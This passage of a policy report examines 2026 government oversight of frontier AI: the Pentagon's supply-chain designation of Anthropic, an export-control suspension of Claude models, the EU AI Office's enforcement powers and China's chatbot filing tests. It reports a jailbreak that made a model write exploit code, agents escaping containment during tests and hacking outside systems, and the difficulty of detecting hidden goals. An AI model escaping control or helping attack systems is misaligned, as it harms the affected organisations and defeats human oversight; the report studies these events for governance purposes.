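Katsas's opinion depends on an argument about future models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply an altered update. The majority also relied on Claude's past refusals of government tasks. In one refusal that the government often cited, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem.

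Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests and supplies new versions. On this interpretation, the Pentagon could probably bring any of these developers within the definition of a supply chain risk, though it would still have to show that an exclusion was necessary. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the CCIA, a trade association whose members include large technology companies, calls the result troubling for contractors. The result is also awkward for evaluation units, which press developers to train stronger refusals into their models, because a buyer can now treat a trained refusal as a supply chain risk.

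### The case for each side

The Pentagon's moral case rests on democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid a kind of surveillance, but neither can remove the head of a private company. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, argued that control over the military belongs to the commander-in-chief, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk.

Anthropic's limits were also less clear than they sound. Honest people could disagree about when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, or whether a drone is fully autonomous if a soldier has five seconds to cancel its attack. A commander can't settle such questions with a supplier in the middle of an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a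 think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he complains that a supplier of critical technology created uncertainty by keeping control over lawful uses.

The Pentagon's technical worry also has some basis. Questioning a model may not reveal a hidden goal, so a buyer has to trust the developer to some extent. But this is equally true of OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model that outsiders can't see into.

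Anthropic's case starts with its knowledge of the product. Like an engineer who won't certify an aircraft for untested conditions, it can refuse some uses without taking command of the military. The company also had reason to want more than a promise to obey the law, since the law on purchased data permits much of what it feared. It offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei promised to provide the models at nominal cost until the change was complete. Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its request for a rehearing that other American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

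Each side's argument supports less than that side wanted. The Pentagon's argument justifies refusing to buy a model with conditions attached, and perhaps keeping that model out of weapons its contractors build, but it doesn't justify forbidding a boot-maker to use Claude. Anthropic's argument justifies declining a sale. It is a poor argument for relying on a supplier's terms of service to protect Americans' privacy, because a government that dislikes the terms can find another supplier, as the Pentagon did the same day.

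### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns. xAI had agreed that week to let the military use Grok on classified systems for all lawful purposes. Hours after the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement that also allowed all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. A few days later, OpenAI added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also planned to keep its models on its own cloud servers, with its own safeguards.

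| Developer | Lawful uses | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (refused the contract) | All but two | The company's own ban on mass surveillance | The company's own ban, until models are reliable enough |
| OpenAI | All | A ban on intentional surveillance, tied to existing law | Human control where law or policy requires it |
| xAI | All | No public limit beyond the law | No public limit beyond the law |

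The OpenAI agreement looks close to what Anthropic wanted, but its limits mostly repeat existing government rules. If the Pentagon changed its policy on autonomous weapons, a limit tied to that policy would change with it. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He apologised for the memo's tone after it leaked.

That may have been too harsh. Safeguards that run on the developer's own servers can block a request, whereas Anthropic had only a contract clause and no way to see whether the military was following it. But OpenAI also had to work with a customer that had just tried to ruin a competitor, which would make it harder to refuse anything later. And Anthropic's offer in February was not so different that Michael gave up on it. He thought a deal was close even after the designation.

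### Mythos during the ban

On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced its plan to share Mythos with selected partners. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and on 17 April Amodei discussed the model with the White House. Around then, news organisations reported that the NSA and NASA were starting to use Mythos, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it.

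NASA broke no ban, because Lin had blocked the government-wide order on 26 March. The NSA, however, belongs to the Department of War, and on 8 April the appeals court had let that department's own exclusion of Anthropic continue. The department's staff had until about 1 September to remove the company's products, so an office still using an old version of Claude was within the rules, but installing a new model is hard to reconcile with the requirement to remove Anthropic's products. No public document shows what permission the NSA had, and the evidence that it used the model at all comes from press reports, which Lin cites but did not test.

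Lin inferred that the government can't have feared sabotage by Anthropic, since it was discussing sensitive work with the company. Another explanation is that officials did distrust Anthropic but needed Mythos anyway. People often keep using a supplier they distrust when nobody else sells the product, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a whole simulated attack in Britain's tests. The risk was also smaller than in combat, because a model that searches code for flaws on an isolated computer can do less harm than one that helps choose targets.

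The government's dependence on Anthropic did not stop it from threatening the company and carrying out those threats. It then made exceptions where it needed the product, for agencies but not for contractors. A small software firm had to remove Claude from its work for the Pentagon in the same months that the NSA was reportedly installing Mythos.

Hegseth's alternative threat, to force Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, is further evidence that the military relied on the model. The more an army needs a product, the more harm an unreliable supplier could do, so the threat doesn't entirely contradict the claim that Anthropic was a danger, although Amodei and Lin both thought it did. But someone worried about that harm would urgently look for a second supplier and test every update, rather than try to cut the company off from its private customers.

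### How a voluntary test becomes a condition of sale

The rest of the industry watched the Anthropic dispute, and Tillipman, who studies government procurement, thinks it helps explain why the leading developers welcomed the voluntary tests in Executive Order 14409. The federal government is the largest buyer, writes the rules for buying, and decides who may sell. It can therefore use its purchasing to get much of what the order does not require, and she describes three ways to do this.

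Congress can tell agencies to buy only products that meet a standard. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, for example, made agencies buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Congress didn't regulate private sales, but suppliers found it cheaper to build one accessible product than two versions, and other customers began to ask for the same accessibility paperwork. Congress has passed no similar law for frontier models.

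A president can set purchasing rules by signing an order, which the White House budget office turns into guidance and agencies turn into contract clauses. This has already happened with Trump's order against "woke AI". The Department of Energy told its purchasing staff to insert a clause on unbiased AI and made compliance a condition of payment. The clause also binds subcontractors at every level, so it can reach a developer that never signed a government contract. A supplier that falsely certifies compliance risks a fraud claim.

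An agency can use informal award criteria to reward bidders for taking part in a test without requiring it. Suppose it scores bids out of 100 and gives five points to developers whose models have been through the government's review. Larkfield, the fictional developer with the hacking model, skips the review and scores 84 for everything else. A rival scores 81 and gets the extra five. Larkfield loses by two points and will probably volunteer next time. Once all the bidders volunteer, the agency can make the review compulsory without much protest.

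Tillipman's best precedent is FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services as secure. It began in 2011 as guidance from the budget office on how agencies should authorise them. Agencies preferred to rely on a shared approval rather than repeat the work, so a firm without one could hardly sell to them. By the time Congress wrote the programme into law in 2022, approval was already a requirement in practice. Approval for frontier models could easily become a requirement in the same way, since few agencies can test a model themselves.

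There is an important difference, though. A cloud company can read the FedRAMP requirements and prepare for them, while the threshold for a covered frontier model is classified. A developer that loses a sale because of that threshold may not be able to find out what it did wrong. (Anthropic got approval at the highest FedRAMP level in June 2025, so such an approval is also no protection against a president.)

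### NSPM-11

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the June instruction to spread frontier models through the national security agencies, is an executive measure with stronger penalties. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with firms that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. Tillipman notes that this includes contracts on which such a firm is only a subcontractor.

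In February Hegseth announced a punishment on social media, and his staff then looked for a law that would support it. The memorandum gives officials a standing instruction to do something similar through ordinary contract terminations, which courts are less likely to overturn. The words "where lawful" still limit them, because under Lin's ruling an agency can't end a contract to punish a company for its opinions. But as Anthropic discovered, it is hard to separate a company's refusal to sell for a particular use from its public explanation of that refusal.

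The memorandum also makes agencies more dependent on AI suppliers. Agencies that follow it will build more of their work around a few frontier models, and will have to drop any supplier that does not comply. Dropping a supplier will be harder the more they rely on its models.

### Whether large suppliers can bargain

AI developers can still push back against the government. Tillipman agrees that contractors lobby, sue and win concessions. Defence firms narrowed the Pentagon's scheme for certifying contractors' cybersecurity and delayed it for years. Technology leaders reportedly derailed the first signing of the June order, and Trump then signed a version with a shorter testing window.

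The firms won these victories together, over the terms of rules that applied to a whole industry, and they remained subject to those rules. Anthropic bargained alone over a single contract. It did well at first, keeping its limits for about two years, and the Pentagon continued to exchange drafts with it until March. A threat to Anthropic's other business changed its position.

The agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, though it gave this estimate in a lawsuit where a large figure helped its case. If that means at least $2 billion, the government was threatening Anthropic with a loss at least 20 times the contract's yearly value. A firm can sensibly risk losing a customer over a principle, but few could risk losing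 20 times as much, or pay for cases in two courts while waiting for a decision.

The objection therefore holds only if the government can withdraw its own business but not other customers'. Lin's ruling removed the most damaging threat, the boycott. The appeals court's ruling preserved a smaller one, since the Pentagon can still stop its contractors from using a disfavoured model in their work for it. Other developers may now resist a little more than they would have in March.

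Tillipman's claim is also most convincing about early testing, the subject she applies it to. Such testing is a relatively small burden for a developer and may improve its product, so a modest reward is enough to make it common practice. Her argument would be weaker as a prediction that developers will accept any term. Bargaining by developers also does not necessarily help the public. They used it in May to shorten the government's time with their models, while Anthropic used it to protect Americans from surveillance. In both cases, the outcome depended on how much each side needed the other, and most such bargains happen in contracts that outsiders never see.

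### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, wrote to Anthropic on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any compulsory licensing of AI models. The letter required the company to get a licence before sharing Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 with any foreign national, including its own employees.

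The bureau used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular item needs an export licence. Officials don't have to publish a rule or consult anyone first. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter could cover a foreign programmer in San Francisco. The penalties for disobedience include prison. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts such decisions from the ordinary administrative challenges that Anthropic brought against Hegseth. The disclaimer in the June order applied only to the testing process in its third section, so it didn't prevent the bureau from using the letter.

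Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut both models down for everybody.

The immediate cause was that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made the model find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic tested the same technique and reported that weaker models could produce the same results. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter that called the threat overstated.

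It isn't clear what the government knew from its own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation had an agreement to examine Anthropic's models before release, but nobody has published whether it tested Fable 5 before launch or what it found. The instruction to stop publishing assessments had become public only three days before the letter. If the center's testers found the weakness, officials tolerated it until Amazon found it too, but if they looked and missed it, the government's review was weaker than an outside company's. The center could disclose what it knew without revealing how the jailbreak worked.

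Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, lifted the controls after about 18 days. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the center called it "extraordinarily strong". The company had also promised to:

- look for security risks and report malicious activity
- share information about new jailbreaks quickly
- give the government access to its frontier models before release
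- set aside computing power for joint research
- work towards a security standard for the whole industry

Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. His letter gave no criteria for judging whether either had happened.

Concern for safety explains why the suspension started. The weakness was real, and Amazon had little reason to exaggerate it. The government let the model return after its own testers had checked the repair, as an overseer should. The center's praise shows that the administration's quarrel with Anthropic hadn't spread to every office.

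Safety concerns explain the form of the suspension less well. The letter restricted only foreigners, though an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. If weaker models could do the same things, suspending these two models protected nobody for long. Five Democratic senators later asked the administration how it distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from a truly dangerous capability, and which laws it plans to use.

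Leverage better explains how the dispute ended. The filter dealt with the jailbreak, but early access to future models and a supply of computing power went well beyond that problem. Anthropic's existing testing agreement was voluntary, whereas breaking the new one would risk another shutdown. There is no evidence that officials planned this from the start. They may have acted in alarm, then noticed how much a company would agree to while its main products were offline. The dispute affected other developers too. When the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to approved customers, OpenAI did so without being sent a letter.

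The June demands still differed from those in February. The Pentagon had wanted Anthropic to remove limits on what the state could do with Claude. The Commerce Department wanted access, tests and a repair, which one would expect, under the complementarity argument, from a government that takes a model's faults seriously. It got them by using a power that has no published criteria and almost no means of appeal, and it can use that power for other ends. When the White House asked Anthropic in September to keep new models from British testers, the company had already learned in June how quickly the government could take a model off the market.

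## The European Union's AI Office

The European Union can also keep a model off the market, but it must follow a published procedure, unlike the US Commerce Department when it suspended Fable 5. The AI Act, passed in 2024, gives this power to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include all frontier models.

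The AI Office can demand documents and access from any firm that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American and Chinese firms, and the Commission can fine those that refuse. Britain's institute, by contrast, needs a developer's consent to test a model. Developers have had duties under the EU's rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

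### From documents to fines

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, starts selling its hacking model Heron in the EU. It must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested Heron, and provide that documentation to the Office on request. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of Heron's training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

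The Act presumes that Heron poses a "systemic risk" if Larkfield used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. Larkfield can argue that it doesn't, but the Commission decides. A developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks of large-scale harm, secure it against theft, and report serious incidents. Most large developers have promised to meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral among the signatories. Meta hasn't signed, so it must show in some other way that it complies.

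If the documents leave questions open, the Office can send Larkfield a request for information. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Larkfield can therefore see what the Office is investigating and object if a question goes beyond it. But the Commission can fine a firm that doesn't respond or gives misleading answers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

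If the answers are insufficient, the Office can run its own tests of Heron after consulting a board of officials from the member states. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly if its scientific panel has sent it a formal warning called a qualified alert. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the Office can demand, including the weights, the source code and every level of access that Larkfield's employees have. The Commission can also make Larkfield switch off any logging that would reveal the test questions. It must specify the access it wants and the deadline. Larkfield can object to an outside expert who lacks the necessary skill or independence, and the Commission must consider whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in the past year.

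If the test reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require Larkfield to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Larkfield can first offer commitments, which the Commission may accept and make binding. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that Larkfield broke the Act, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping Heron off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The procedural rules don't provide a separate hearing before such an order, so Larkfield would probably have to ask the EU's courts to suspend it.

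Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send Larkfield its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. Larkfield can then ask for the documents behind the findings, with other firms' secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole file if they agree not to share it with Larkfield. The fine can be up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to firms with a turnover above €500 million, so a firm with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Larkfield can appeal to the Court of Justice of the EU, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

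Almost four months would pass before any fine if Larkfield had a month to answer questions, the Office tested Heron for two months, and Larkfield then used its 21 days. Larkfield might have replaced Heron by then, since the British institute estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months.

### The first requests

The Office first used its powers in late August 2026, when it sent two sets of requests for information. One went to leading developers and covered security, outside evaluation, and how they monitor models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August.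 The earlier date seems more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents AI developers before the Office. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, didn't name the recipients when she spoke to the news site Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

In October she said publicly that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into three organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, reports that the Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every instance in which a model had escaped containment, including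 whether it had affected the EU and what the company had changed since. This breadth was sensible, because OpenAI took until September to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

A Commission official said in July that both companies had told the Commission about the summer's two main incidents before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Australia, which had no reporting law, had to wait longer. The comparison is imperfect because the companies were about to publish the other incidents anyway, but it is some evidence that companies inform officials sooner when those officials will soon be able to fine them.

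The Act may not cover these incidents. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents broke out during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt, and legal experts disagree. The Commission can argue that a developer's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers a model's whole life, including its development. If the courts accepted the narrower interpretation, the Office could ask how a developer tests the models it sells but could do little about a dangerous test of a model not yet on the market.

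By early December the Commission had published no answers from the companies, and it doesn't appear to have opened formal proceedings or fined a developer under these rules.

### Who would do the testing

The Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to Soares, including 38 on its AI safety team and 34 on its regulation and compliance team. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but the Commission had only proposed these posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Because the Office had so few people, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that wants strict enforcement, advised it to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. A member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act wrote, in an article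 that the European Business Review reproduced, that two of the Office's units should have more than 200 staff between them.

The Office can hire outside help. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, mostly divided by type of risk. It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler, and opened a channel for whistleblowers. Contractors can build tests faster than a public body can recruit people to build them, but the Office's own staff still have to be able to judge the quality of the work.

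The Commission appointed the scientific panel in June 2026. Its members serve in a personal capacity and don't represent governments or firms. If the panel issues a qualified alert, the Office can start an investigation without waiting for a company's paperwork. No public document mentions an alert so far. The panel contributed questions to the requests about the escaped agents. At its meeting on 23 November, it was still deciding the scope of its first work on cyberattacks, loss of control and other risks.

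There is no public evidence that the AI Office has tested any frontier model. The EU obtained restricted American models, but they went to ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. In late May, Anthropic first proposed giving ENISA access to Mythos, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a syndicated Bloomberg story. Months of argument about the terms followed. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* reported in June that one issue was how much access Anthropic would get to European systems while ENISA used the model. The White House's restrictions on foreigners caused further delay.

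By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra.

ENISA helps to defend networks and has no power over AI developers, so the EU got access to Mythos by asking, as Britain did. The AI Office couldn't compel access in May, because its powers weren't yet enforceable. Even now it might struggle to demand access to Mythos 5.1, because its powers cover models on the EU market and Anthropic released that one only to American partners. The terms of ENISA's access don't seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether ENISA may share its results with the AI Office.

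### An overseer inside a promoter

The AI Office belongs to the Commission department that also promotes European technology. In Virkkunen's title, "tech sovereignty" comes before security. The office's safety and compliance teams have 72 of its 145 staff, and the rest work in four other teams, whose jobs include encouraging research and the use of AI. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres.

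This conflict of interest is likely to benefit mainly European developers. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for such models with self-regulation, partly to protect companies like Mistral. They failed, but the same governments still want a European competitor to OpenAI. The Commission could be lenient with Mistral, or stricter with American firms than it would be with a European one. There is no public evidence that it has done either, but outsiders can't compare how it treats these companies without knowing which ones received the August requests and what it asked each of them.

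When the developer is American, pressure from Washington is the larger problem. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. The Commission negotiates the EU's trade agreements as well as enforcing the AI Act, so before it fines OpenAI, somebody will point out what new tariffs would cost European carmakers. *Enforcement spotlight* (2025), by the European think tank CFG, had already reported that trade talks were affecting enforcement of the EU's digital laws.

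The EU also depends on American software. If the Commission withdrew a widely used American model, European companies and public offices would lose access to it. So far the Commission has kept its powers over developers while easing other parts of the Act. Amendments in July postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as many police uses, to December 2027, but kept the August date for enforcement against general-purpose models.

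### What the Act leaves to governments

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a company. EU governments insisted on this exclusion partly because the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

| Situation | What the Act covers |
|---|---|
| Larkfield sells Heron to the public | The Office can question, test and fine Larkfield |
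| A police force uses Heron to assess suspects | Duties for high-risk uses from December 2027, which national authorities enforce |
| An intelligence service uses the public version | Larkfield's duties continue, but the service's use is outside the Act |
| Larkfield builds a system for the service alone | The system is outside the Act |
| The service lends that system to border police | The Act applies to the new use |

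A public sale therefore keeps the developer under supervision but doesn't subject the intelligence service to inspection. The Office could find that Heron's safeguards are weak, and the service would benefit from knowing it. But if the service found the weakness first, the Act wouldn't require it to tell the Office.

A special version is likely to have fewer safeguards than the public one, just as Claude Gov had fewer limits on its use, and it would get less outside scrutiny. Lawyers could argue about where the exclusion ends, because its text refers to AI systems (finished products) rather than the models inside them. If the exclusion doesn't extend to models, the Office could still question Larkfield about the model that both versions share, but it would first have to learn that the special version existed.

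This is a realistic possibility, since France's armed forces have an agreement to use Mistral's models, which Mistral also sells to the public. CFG's *Enforcement spotlight spring 2026* (2026) warns that a platform such as Palantir's can operate both inside and outside the exclusion without meaningful EU oversight.

Governments bargained for exceptions in policing too. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban police from using live facial recognition and similar tools in public places. In the final negotiations that December, the member states won exceptions for finding victims of crimes such as trafficking, stopping an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency the police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. A country must pass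 its own law to use the exceptions. When police register high-risk systems in the EU's database, the public can't read the entries.

The EU has separated some of the roles that the US government combines. The Commission oversees AI developers but runs no spy agency, so it gains little from keeping a software flaw secret. The member governments that do run such agencies have only an advisory vote, through the board, on whether the Office should test a model. But they shaped the Act and kept their own most sensitive uses of AI out of it.

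### Powers without tests

Supporters of the Act argue that legal powers make an overseer independent. A developer that dislikes a report can't withdraw from the Office's supervision, as it could from an agreement with Britain's institute. The Office also doesn't have to offer companies anything in return for answers. If the White House asked American developers to refuse the Office access, they would have to choose between annoying their own government and risking their sales to about 450 million people. Britain couldn't threaten a loss that large even if it passed a similar law.

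These powers make the Office independent of developers, but it still answers to the Commission. The Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently, whereas commissioners who want investment and a trade deal can influence the Office. The procedural rules also do not require the Office to publish its test results.

Sceptics reply that powers achieve little without staff or access, and the record so far supports them. The AI Office can demand a model's weights but has not yet published any tests, while Britain's institute, which has no such powers, has tested more than 30 models and published many of its findings. But the Office has had enforcement powers for only four months, and a regulator would normally ask questions before demanding source code.

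Putting a law in place probably takes longer than hiring staff. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and more than five years passed before it could fine a developer under these rules. Britain announced its taskforce in April 2023 and published its first technical results 13 months later. Britain still has no bill, whereas the EU could use its powers properly within a year or two if it pays for more testers. However, more staff wouldn't help with models that developers keep out of Europe, which may be the most dangerous ones.

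The Office is now looking for help from evaluators who work inside the developers. On 27 November it announced a workshop for January 2027 on embedded evaluation, in which outsiders get the same access as an employee to a company's models, staff and documents for an extended period. This could bring experts closer to the internal tests in which agents have escaped. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who should judge the evaluators' qualifications, how much they may publish, and on what grounds a developer could redact or delay a report. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an earlier workshop that also discussed evaluators' independence. If developers choose these evaluators and control what they publish, the Office will again depend on developers' consent for much of what it knows.

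## China's combination of filing, promotion and state use

Since August 2023, a Chinese company has needed official approval before launching a public chatbot, whereas the EU's AI Office normally acts after a model goes on sale. The requirement covers generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). In practice, that includes almost any chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the review. Its head is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

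### How a service gets approved

The developer first gives the cyberspace office of its province or city its terms of use, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and a security assessment of its service. The local office checks the documents and tries out the model, then passes the case to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in Beijing, which decides whether to issue a filing number. A company that only builds an app on a model that already has a filing number registers with the local office instead.

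TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, set out the tests in February 2024, and a national standard that replaced its document in November 2025 kept most of the design. The developer has to check for 31 risks, including breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, violations of privacy, and wrong answers in fields such as medicine. The 2024 document set these minimums:

| What the developer checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
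|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The last test requires the model to answer harmless questions about China's political system, history and culture, so developers can't pass it with a model that avoids politics altogether.

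Officials then put their own questions to the model. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they sometimes did this in the developer's office. An employee of one company said that the company failed the first time without getting a clear explanation, and that the whole process took months.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that the CAC had approved 1,245 services and local offices had registered 955 apps by 31 October 2026. These figures don't count models or companies, since one company can file several services. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the number of approved services at 748 at the end of 2025, so the CAC approved 497 in the next ten months, including more than two a day in September and October. The CAC doesn't seem to publish refusals or test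 results, so a customer can learn that a service passed but not how well.

After a service launches, the 2023 rules still let officials inspect it and require its provider to explain its training data and algorithms. Officials also run enforcement campaigns. In the first phase of one in 2026, they acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum post that draws on research by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety group, describes such enforcement as "selective and uneven".

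### Political content and dangerous capability

The filing tests measure a model's responses to ordinary users, while tests of dangerous capability measure what the model can do for someone determined to misuse it. A model that is able to give instructions for making a nerve agent but refuses when asked would pass the filing tests and fail a test of dangerous capability.

The pass marks work better for political control than for preventing weapons misuse. A model can give bad answers to 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse and still pass. The developer's keyword filter can catch many of the remaining political errors, and one that gets through does limited damage, but a single correct answer about a nerve agent could be enough for a murderer. Keyword filters also run on the developer's servers, so they have no effect when someone downloads a model's weights and runs it elsewhere, which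 is possible with many leading Chinese models.

The 2023 rules also exclude research and any model that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. The filing system therefore wouldn't cover an agent that escaped from a Chinese developer's internal test, as OpenAI's agent did.

Chinese officials and scholars acknowledge some of these gaps. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC technical centre, said in September that China still lacked regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards, as CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan has said that Chinese rules don't require regular red-teaming of frontier models and rely mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems in time, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter.

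Official attention to dangerous capabilities has grown. On 14 September TC260 released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it drafted with companies and research institutes under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, found that the framework covers the catastrophic risks that worry American legislators, alongside threats to China's official ideology. The framework also classes foreign export controls as a safety risk. It isn't binding, but China has begun to draft a mandatory standard for the safety of AI agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

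China could use its filing system to test models for dangerous capabilities without creating a new institution. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk on Concordia AI's research, Kwan Yee Ng argues that officials could extend the registry and the developers' self-assessments to frontier risks. Officials would need different tests and people able to judge the results. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, regulators still focus on content, and leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance.

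### The bodies that study frontier risks

China's official-sounding counterpart to the British institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Asia Society reports that it doesn't test models itself. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) judge in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that it can credibly claim government support, though its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

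Some of its members do test models. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which sorted Chinese and foreign models into green, yellow and red zones for seven kinds of risk. No model reached the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the testers couldn't rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Concordia AI, which isn't a state body, ran the biological and chemical tests. The laboratory has since updated the work.

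The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, is closer to the regulators. In July 2025 it published safety ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". ChinAI reports that CAICT anonymises most of its results, as Britain's institute did at first. CAICT also found that the rate of harmful answers from one Chinese reasoning model tripled when testers tried to provoke them. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell whether it rose from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

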